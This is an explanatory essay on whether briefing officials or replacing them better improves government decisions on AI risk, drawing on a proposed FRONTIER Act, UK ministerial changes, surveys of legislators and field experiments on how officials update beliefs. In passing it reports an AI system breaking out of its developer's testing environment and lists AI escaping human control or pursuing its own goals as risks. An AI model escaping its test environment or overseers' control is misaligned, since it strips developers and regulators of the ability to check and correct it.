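# Informing officials or changing who holds office: two routes to better government decisions on AI risk

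## The two routes and what counts as a better decision

Governments now decide how companies may build, test and release advanced AI systems. The risks include AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and AI systems escaping the control of the people who run them. Most officials who make these decisions are not AI specialists. "Official" here means anyone who makes or prepares public decisions, including legislators, ministers, their staff, civil servants and regulators. The two broad routes to better decisions are informing current officials and changing who holds office.

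The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, illustrates the difference. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to hire an outside body, called an independent verification organization, to assess whether their safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, this requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that causes 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A verifier that judged such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

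An undecided member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which holds the bill, might assume that developers would in effect grade their own work. The member might then sign on after an aide explains that verifiers would have access to unredacted company records at any time. The result can also change when members lose their seats. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that at least four of the committee's Republicans lost in November 2026, and that the Democrat Frank Pallone is in line to take the chair from the Republican Brett Guthrie in January. The committee could treat the next version of the bill quite differently even if nobody on it has changed their mind.

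*Informing* means giving knowledge to people already in a post to try to improve their decisions, through briefings, courses, exercises or demonstrations. *Replacement* means changing policy by changing who holds a post, through hiring, appointment or election. *Conversion* means that someone changes their position on an issue while staying in the same post.

Informing an official may or may not convert them. Officials can learn a great deal and still vote as before, perhaps with better amendments, and they can also convert for reasons that have little to do with knowledge, such as pressure from party leaders. Their public statements are a poor guide to which of these happened. When Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, joined the bill's sponsors, she pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan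 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). However, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists her among the supporters of the discussion draft from which the bill grew, which came out seven weeks earlier, so her support seems to predate the incident.

### Informed, expert, sympathetic

An informed official holds accurate beliefs about what the systems can do, where specialists disagree, and what a proposed rule would change. An expert official has the training to judge technical claims without relying on someone else. A sympathetic official already gives AI risk the priority that a given advocate wants, so the same person can be sympathetic to one group and an obstacle to another. An official can be informed or expert without being sympathetic, but the three are easy to confuse if one assumes that anyone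 who understood the technology would agree with the advocate.

An official with a doctorate in machine learning may think the risk of catastrophe is small. Such an official is expert and may be very well informed, but is not sympathetic to an advocate of strict rules. A primer on how AI models work would not help the advocate, who would need new evidence on the disputed point or a different office-holder. Obernolte is a milder example. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, as a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since been reworking the bill to widen incident reporting and leave more room for strict state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by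 the end of November. Ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the reason.

The opposite case is an official who fears an AI catastrophe and backs the bill because they wrongly believe it puts an outside checker into every company that trains a powerful model. A company could train a model above the bill's computing threshold (10²⁶ operations) and, if its revenue and spending were low enough, have to do little more than publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. This official's support will satisfy an advocate who only counts votes, but not anyone who cares how officials reach their decisions. An honest briefing might lead the official to stop supporting the bill.

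Fellowship programmes, which place technically trained people in government offices for a limited term, can count as either route, depending on whose decision is at issue. They change who holds the staff post, and a fellow's effect there depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have had the job. The fellow also informs the legislator, who keeps the seat but hears different advice.

### Who decides

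The two routes are open to different degrees at different posts, because people come into those posts in different ways.

| How people get the post | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Election | President, members of Congress, governors, state legislators | Members of the House of Commons |
| Appointment | Heads of departments and agencies, White House advisers | Ministers, most members of the House of Lords, the prime minister's adviser on AI |
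| Hiring | Legislators' and committee staff, technical staff in agencies | Civil servants, AI Security Institute staff, MPs' staff |

In the United States, Congress has the widest powers but has so far passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Legislators rely on staff to read bills, meet outside groups and draft text, so unelected aides can shape what members see. In the executive branch, the president appoints the people who run the departments and has added a White House task force on AI. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests AI models for the federal government. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for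 AI Safety* (2026).

State legislatures have moved faster. California and New York passed transparency laws for the most advanced models, and the Illinois legislature then passed a bill that adds independent audits, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. It would create an appointed official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. So a legislator who votes for the Act, for whatever reason, also leaves a good deal of later policy to whoever gets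 that job.

British voters elect members of Parliament, and the prime minister chooses ministers from among them and from the unelected House of Lords. The prime minister can also appoint people from outside Parliament and give them seats in the Lords. The UK government's July list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), includes two ministers who were to receive seats this way, Anas Sarwar and Ruth Mackenzie. That month the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department and moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, into the Cabinet Office (UK government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*). According to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*, all eight of the Cabinet Office's ministers changed. But a near-total change of ministers can still leave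 the person who knows a subject in charge of it. Kanishka Narayan, who had been minister for AI and online safety in the old department, kept the AI brief and now attends Cabinet.

### Two standards for a better decision

A decision is better by a process standard when the official holds accurate beliefs and has considered the relevant evidence, including evidence that points the other way. It is better by an outcome standard when it has better consequences. The two standards can disagree, because a careful legislator can vote for a rule that fails and a careless one can vote for one that happens to work.

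People who disagree about AI can share the process standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar one. It surveys the science, with advisers from more than 30 countries, and makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

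Judging outcomes means weighing those two mistakes against each other. Roughly, a safety rule is worth having if the size of the harm, multiplied by how much the rule lowers its probability, exceeds the losses the rule causes through delayed medicines, slower growth or ground lost to other countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $500 billion and a rule costs $5 billion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. An official who expects a reduction of three points should vote for it, while one who expects a tenth of a point should vote against it, though both may have read the same studies. The FRONTIER Act requires the same kind of judgement, since it treats safeguards as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There are no agreed figures for the benefits or the risk.

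Those who want stricter rules argue that companies in a race cannot hold back alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or release. He argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). One safety group objected that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said that government had done too little to regulate AI.

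David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and was previously the White House's lead on AI, is among the best-known voices on the other side. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks does not object to companies slowing down voluntarily, but he would use product liability rather than official approvals to discipline them. The economic argument is that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adds the strategic argument that other countries would continue their work during an American pause.

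The fixed-cost argument is strong against rules that apply to everyone. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which requires verification only once spending reaches $10 billion. But that exemption has a drawback, because many safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the bill by arguing that it reduces the risk of locking in bad rules early, because it leaves technical standards to the verifiers, who can update them.

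Supporters and opponents of AI regulation can use both routes. An opponent can brief legislators on compliance costs, just as a safety group can brief them on dangerous capabilities, and both can back candidates. Trump chose Clayton, an opponent of a pause, to lead the White House task force. Companies also inform officials. OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a roundtable with lawmakers, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Sacks calls Amodei's similar proposals "regulatory capture". Both routes risk capture, in which an outside interest that supplies the people, money or information steers public decisions.

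### What a field experiment can show

On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might outrun human control, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by the prime minister. The AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a letter, which it published that day at the prime minister's request, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Informing officials looks powerful if one compares the government's position before and after the briefing.

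But a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the briefing caused the new policy, because too much else had happened. Burnham had become prime minister only in July. A cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of two AI laboratories that weekend. The technology had also advanced. Burnham said the prospect of AI that builds better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The new policy might have followed from the briefing, the change of prime minister, the attack, or some mixture of these.

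A field experiment can estimate how a briefing affects officials' decisions. Researchers take officials at their ordinary work, choose some at random to receive a real briefing, and compare them with the rest. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike on average in party, prior interest and everything else. A cyberattack or a scandal in the middle of the study reaches both groups. If 15% of the briefed legislators then cosponsor a bill (publicly sign on to a colleague's bill) and 10% of the others do, the best estimate of the briefing's effect is five percentage points.

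How far to trust the estimate depends on how many legislators are in the experiment. With 100 in each group, chance alone could easily produce such a gap, and the plausible range for the true effect runs from about minus 4 points to plus 14. With 1,000 in each group, the range narrows to between 2 and 8. Congress has only 535 voting members, and even an experiment on all of them would leave a range that just includes zero. That is one reason to study state legislators, who number more than 7,000.

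Random assignment still leaves several problems. Legislators talk to one another, so information from a briefing can reach the comparison group and make the effect look smaller than it is. Researchers usually measure an early step, such as a meeting or a signature, rather than whether a law passes. A result on another subject may not apply to AI, where the facts change within months and the parties are still forming their positions. Seats in Congress and Cabinet posts are not randomly assigned, so most evidence on replacing officials has to come from weaker designs.

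## What officials know about AI and whom they hear from

A briefing can improve an official's decision only if the official lacks relevant knowledge, and many officials think they lack it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 1,028 elected officials of US counties, municipalities and townships, about half of them in 2022 and the rest in 2023. Just over half did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% did. In Britain, only 23% of members of Parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll for a network of AI policy professionals. In another YouGov poll for Appraise, just 6% of MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, Carter reports in *Only 6%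 of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

Results from 2023 are old by the standards of AI, and the 2024 election replaced about half of the House of Commons. The surveys also measure confidence rather than knowledge. Hatz and colleagues did not test anyone on facts, and an official who feels uninformed may know more than a confident colleague.

Surveys of congressional aides are more recent, but they measure opinions, which aides can hold without knowing how AI companies test their models. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported that 57% of aides in early 2026 favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules, a wording that is hard to disagree with. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported on another survey from the same series, in which 86% of aides wanted government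 to regulate AI (77% of those working for Republicans and 96% of those working for Democrats).

### Which risks state committees name

What officials write is better evidence. By 2025, legislatures and governors in 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and recommend policy, and 18 of these had published reports. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, recorded every risk that the 18 reports mention. They compared these risks with a catalogue of more than 700 that other researchers had drawn from 65 documents, most of them academic.

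| Risk | Committee reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
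| AI that pursues its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

The committees paid as much attention to discrimination and misinformation as the researchers did. But only three of the 18 reports mention cyberattacks or weapons, and none mentions AI that pursues its own goals. These risks are close to those the FRONTIER Act is meant to address. The *International AI Safety Report* has separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

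Committee members may have heard of the risks their reports left out. Migineishvili and colleagues point out that they chose the research documents because they list risks, so those documents would be expected to list more than the committee reports. Eleven committees aimed to help their state's economy grow and ten to improve its services, and defence against weapons is mostly a federal job. The reports are one to six years old. Still, a legislator who relied on one of these reports would have learned little about catastrophic risk.

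The reports also give few of the details that someone drafting a bill would need. Several recommend rules for "high-risk" systems or against "misuse" without defining either term. Vermont's committee advised against new regulations for the time being, and Connecticut's recommended a permanent advisory committee.

### Time and staff

Officials have little time to fill these gaps themselves. A British MP typically has a team of two to five people, who also handle letters and casework from constituents. American state legislatures vary widely. California's legislators work full time and have professional staff, while New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year and the Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years. Vermont representative Monique Priestley said in Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* that in most statehouses only one or two people try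 to lead on AI, and they face some of the world's largest companies. She called it "a very isolating experience".

Congress has far more staff, but according to testimony by Noveck (2025), a scholar of digital government, its committees employ about 40% fewer people than in 1980. In-house expertise at its research, audit and budget offices has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Noveck also argues that the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* moved responsibility for complex subjects from agency specialists to overstretched congressional offices. Under the ruling, judges need no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

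Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technology. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from both chambers oversaw the office. Its staff worked with outside experts on long studies, which usually set out several policy options without picking one. A new Republican majority stopped the office's funding in 1995 as part of cuts to Congress's own budget.

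Two other congressional bodies now do parts of that work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has had a science and technology team since 2019 that writes similar assessments. The Congressional Research Service writes background papers and answers members' questions. The old office had a board of legislators from both parties that chose its subjects, which gave members of each party a reason to trust its work. Neither of the other two bodies has such a board.

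Wilson (2026), of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, asked the House for $1 million to set up a nonpartisan office that would train members and staff to adopt new technology. This training would help them use AI but would not necessarily help them judge its risks.

### Where the information comes from

Officials with so little time depend on whoever reaches them, and they differ over whom they want to hear. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, following up an earlier email experiment on AI, and received survey responses from 129 offices in 44 states. Respondents ranked seven groups by how important it is to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. But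 when asked specifically about AI ethics or national security, the parties ranked academics equally high.

The survey predates ChatGPT and had a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. With 129 responses, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and it is larger for results within one party.

**Staff** are officials' closest source of information, and they now put many of their own questions to AI. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). That puts AI level with experts and web searches. Congressional aides use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and to draft amendments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An aide to the Florida Republican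 Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of the annual defence bill. AI companies' products therefore help to brief the people who write rules for those companies, though these figures do not show whether the answers favour the companies.

Colleagues can help officials check what they hear from others. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, started a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" in 2025. By March 2026 it had nine members from seven states, all Democrats. Bores told Axios that lobbyists had been going from state to state and "sometimes saying different things to different people". The members compare what they hear and share draft text. While Bores was working on New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, others in the group worried that a weakened section on outside audits would become the most any state could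 pass. Partly for that reason, Bores and a co-sponsor removed the section and saved it for another bill.

**Company lobbyists** have shifted their attention from the president's staff to Congress as decisions on AI have moved there. The shift came after the White House published its plan for federal AI rules in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026).

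British ministers must disclose their meetings with outside organisations. Two members of a group called Torchbearer Community, one of whom posts online as lgonza, used these disclosures to count 530 meetings about AI across government from October 2024 to December 2025. The science and technology department, which then led on AI, held 314 of them, or about five a week. Industry participants at the department's meetings outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind appeared 37 times, while everyone outside industry appeared 28 times in total.

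The compilers have an interest in the result. Torchbearer works with ControlAI, which briefs politicians on the danger of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks). Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The post declares this conflict. It also argues that donors should give ControlAI more money, and a large imbalance in access supports that argument. But the figures come from official disclosures, so anyone can check them.

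The imbalance is hard to interpret, partly because ministers meet technology companies about data centres, investment and government contracts as well as safety rules. The disclosures omit the advice ministers get from civil servants and the AI Security Institute, but they also omit informal contacts and companies' meetings with ministers' political advisers. The count does not measure whose arguments ministers accept.

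**Public consultations** are open to everyone, but few people take part. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three consultations on AI, which drew 510 comments in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, while academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones. The paper found little sign that any of the three governments responded to the comments.

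Official scientific reports give officials an overview that no single company controls. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which began with a request from governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. AI companies, civil society groups and government-nominated experts commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. A yearly report ages quickly, so officials who rely on an old one may underestimate what AI can do. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

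**News of incidents can reach officials who ignore everything else**, particularly if the incident is local. In 2019 Idaho legislators were debating a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. According to Jacobson and colleagues, this interested legislators who had opposed the bill.

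### Shared worries, different remedies

Democrats and Republicans have agreed more about the risks of AI than about what to do about them. In the survey of legislators by Jacobson and colleagues, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support more government expertise in AI, so even efforts to inform officials can divide the parties.

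Hatz and colleagues found a similar pattern among local officials. Republicans and Democrats expected much the same effects from AI, but Republicans were less keen on most of the proposed policies. Support for regulation rose between 2022 and 2023, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials' expectations about particular effects, such as those on jobs or surveillance, did not change significantly, but their overall view of AI's long-term effects became much gloomier. The 2022 and 2023 surveys reached different people, so they cannot show whether any individual official changed their mind.

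Jacobson and colleagues also studied whether and how four subjects of early AI legislation divided the parties. An Idaho bill on software used in bail decisions at first required that the software be free of bias. This set off an argument about race, and the Republican sponsor shifted his focus to the fact that nobody could see how the software worked. The final version only required developers to open their records to the public, and it passed unanimously. A trade group for companies that insure bail helped draft it. Those companies lose business when courts release more people without bail, so the legislators were learning about AI from an industry that the software threatened.

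In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, by contrast, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, but some Republicans who had spoken against it voted for a 2022 bill to limit facial recognition by police and schools. Civil rights and consumer groups supported the insurance bill, the insurance industry opposed it, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it.

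The Republicans might have supported the second bill even without the academics, because it dealt with the government's own use of AI and no established industry was united against it. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that became law. Still, their cases show that even when legislators accept that there is a problem, their support can depend on the remedy and on who opposes it.

### Ignorance or unwillingness

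One objection to informing officials at all is that they already know enough and hold back because acting would hurt them politically. By 2023, 74% of local officials wanted government to regulate AI, and most congressional aides now agree, yet Congress has passed no broad AI law. A legislator may fear party leaders, the loss of investment to another state, or the industry-funded political groups that spend heavily against supporters of stricter rules, and a briefing on AI risk doesn't remove those fears.

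The objection is partly right, but support for "regulation" in a survey is weak evidence that an official knows enough to act. An official can want AI regulated without having the considerable expertise needed to judge whether the FRONTIER Act's audits would catch a dangerous model, or whether its $10 billion spending threshold is too high. Even Bores, who was already willing to regulate and knew the subject well, changed a bill after learning how lobbyists might use its text in other states.

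Ignorance and unwillingness can also cause each other. Learning about AI takes time, and officials who see no chance to act on what they learn have little reason to do it. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 57% of local officials thought it unlikely that their government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, which may be why some of them were uninformed.

A field experiment on briefings could show whether lack of knowledge keeps legislators from supporting a bill, if researchers tested all the legislators' knowledge before and after the briefings and recorded who cosponsored the bill. If the briefed legislators learn more and cosponsor more often, lack of knowledge was part of the obstacle. If they learn more but act as before, the obstacle is probably something else, such as incentives or an honest belief that the bill would do more harm than good. If they learn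 nothing, the first test would help show whether they already knew the material or the briefing failed to teach them.

Researchers can also look for cases where officials' incentives change but their knowledge does not. They can compare what legislators say anonymously with how they vote in public, or watch members who no longer face re-election. The members of the Energy and Commerce Committee who lost their seats in November can still vote until January. If several of them now backed rules they had opposed in October, fear of voters or donors would explain their earlier opposition better than ignorance would, unless they had learned something important in between. This evidence would be imperfect, since departing members may want jobs in the industry and have only a few weeks to act.

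## Whether informed officials change their beliefs and their actions

To change a legislator's vote on the FRONTIER Act, a briefing has to convince the legislator of something new, such as that outside audits would catch flaws that developers miss. That belief then has to outweigh everything else that bears on the vote. Researchers have run experiments on both steps, but nearly all of them dealt with topics far from AI.

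### How far evidence moves beliefs

Some of the closest measurements of officials' beliefs come from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) recruited 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official used a tablet to estimate privately how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. Most then saw the result of a real study of such a programme, from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole, and estimated again.

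On average, officials moved their estimates about one-third of the way from their old opinion to the study's result. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read of a gain of 0.1 would typically end up at about 0.3. For comparison, an extra year of high school in Brazil raises test scores by about 0.2. The officials also wanted the information. When given 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, they offered an average of 45 of them, worth about $36, to learn a study's result.

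Individual officials responded differently to the study. About 28% did not change their estimates, 43% moved part of the way towards the study's result, 13% overshot it and 15% moved away from it. Some of this variation is noise, because the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their opinions. However, officials paid too little attention to sample size. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight relative to their own opinions. It should have received about 11 times as much weight if the studies differed in reliability only because of sample size.

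The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran a similar exercise with people at a World Bank workshop on evaluating programmes. According to Hjort and colleagues, the median participant gave a hypothetical study about half the weight, and a substantial share did not change their beliefs. Participants also paid too little attention to statistical precision. Unlike the Brazilians, they responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, which would make them too optimistic about the policies they work on.

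Lee (2022), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, showed American local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, and their views also moved towards the experts'. This was true both when Lee compared them with officials who had not seen the evidence and when Lee compared their own views before and after. The officials who had started furthest from the evidence changed their views most. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis and got nearly identical results, with officials in both parties moving towards the experts.

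The officials whose beliefs were furthest from the evidence moved most, which is encouraging but partly a matter of arithmetic. An official who already agrees with the experts can't move any closer to them, and one who always moves a third of the way toward a study's finding will move most when they start furthest from it.

Officials in these surveys might also shift their answers to please the researchers, or forget what they read by the following week. A second Brazilian experiment is somewhat reassuring. Hjort and colleagues invited mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes raise tax payments by about 12%. Between 15 and 24 months later, officials in municipalities whose mayor had attended gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about 20% closer to that figure than those in the comparison group. The estimates of tax staff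 improved as well as those of mayors, so the mayors had probably passed on what they learned, or the printed summary of the session.

### Officials who did not move

Results from Danish politicians were much less encouraging. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 of them to interpret simple figures on the performance of service providers. When the figures compared a public provider with a private one, politicians tended to misread results that went against their views on privatisation. This is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes or wants. Politicians who received additional figures relied even more on their prior attitudes.

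In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) tried to correct legislators' beliefs about their voters by inviting 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought.

What the officials had at stake may partly explain why these results differ from the Brazilian ones. Few mayors have built a career on how much preschool programmes help. Many Danish politicians have campaigned for or against private provision, so a table about two providers was also evidence about whether they had been right. Legislators may also regard knowing their district as their own area of expertise, and weigh a dashboard built from a national survey against what they have learned from years of local meetings. Delivery matters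 too. Nearly nine in ten of Kalla and Porter's legislators never saw the numbers, whereas Hjort and colleagues showed the evidence to officials who had agreed to take part.

Officials can also learn a lot and still disagree. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed American officials and members of the public about the same facts. The officials' beliefs were consistently more accurate, but Democratic and Republican officials were as far apart as Democrats and Republicans in the public.

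Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how this can happen without bias. The rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Suppose three legislators are considering whether outside audits would catch dangerous flaws in AI models. They learn of a trial in which auditors found a flaw that the organisers had hidden. All three agree that this result is three times as likely if audits work as if they do not (the numbers in this example are invented).

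| Legislator | Belief before | Odds before | Odds after (× 3) | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Undecided | 40% | 0.67 | 2 | 67% |
| Supporter | 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 82% |

Every legislator's confidence that audits work has risen by more than 20 percentage points, but the gap between the sceptic and the supporter has barely changed (from 40 points to 39). If each would vote for audits only when at least 50% sure that audits work, the trial has changed one vote out of three. The supporter would have voted for audits anyway, and the sceptic still votes against them. A fourth legislator, who suspected the organisers of rigging the trial, would think the result equally likely whether or not audits work, and so would multiply the odds by one and keep the same belief.

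So an official who ignores a study may not be reasoning badly. The Danish result is stronger evidence of bias than the 28% of Brazilian officials who did not change their beliefs, because the Danish politicians misread figures that had a correct interpretation.

### Which evidence officials act on

Officials can also respond to evidence without noticing whether it is any good. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 1,713 US local government employees saw pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice and staff wellbeing. A table listed 15 randomly varied details of each programme, such as its cost and how researchers had tested it. The employees chose which programme, if either, they would recommend.

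| Difference between programmes | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 |
| Fits existing staff, budgets and programmes | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
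| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (could be chance) |

A large effect led to recommendations whether it came from a randomised experiment or a focus group, even though focus groups are a poor way to measure effects. Employees also rated a study as more rigorous when it reported a large effect, although nothing else about it had changed. Large effects led to over 10 points more recommendations when the table gave them as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. A safeguard that lowers a risk from 2% to 1% is therefore likely to impress an official more if it is described as halving the risk.

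Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed responded. About 72% of respondents leaned Democratic. Just 2.5% held elected office, so the results apply more to local government staff than to politicians. The Brazilian officials did give some extra weight to larger studies, perhaps because they saw one or two facts about each study instead of 15. Still, the finding should concern anyone who judges decisions by whether officials weigh the evidence well. Rigorous studies of AI risk are scarce and dramatic estimates are common, so an adviser who cites a large estimate from a bad study could persuade officials more than a careful adviser would.

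### From belief to action

Hjort and colleagues also checked whether the session on tax letters changed what municipalities did. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a national convention in 2016, and about 38% of those invited came. More than a year later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

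The size of the effect is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of about zero to 21 points. Inviting a mayor raised the chance of adoption by only about four points, less than attending did, because most invited mayors went elsewhere. An organiser who cannot make officials attend should plan on about four points.

Other details suggest that the information itself led municipalities to adopt the letters. Attendance did not affect their use of online procurement or of financial rewards for paying tax, neither of which the session recommended. Mayors who could not run for another term adopted the letters about as often as the rest, so the hope of re-election does not seem to explain the result. But Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that a bare recommendation, without any research behind it, would have worked as well. It was also easy to persuade mayors to use the letters, because they cost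 little, bring in money and can be sent without winning a vote.

**Briefing legislators** is closer to what AI advocates do. In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus of an unnamed southern state legislature, a group of members from both parties with an interest in veterans' affairs. In the experiment described in Zelizer (2018), *Legislating while Learning*, he asked 76 of the 99 members of the lower house for a meeting, and all 76 agreed. The experiment covered 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Zelizer gave each legislator one-page reports on four of them, chosen at random, and discussed the four for about 15 minutes in total. Each report set out the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill would have stopped officer-training courses from using up students' entitlement to a state scholarship.

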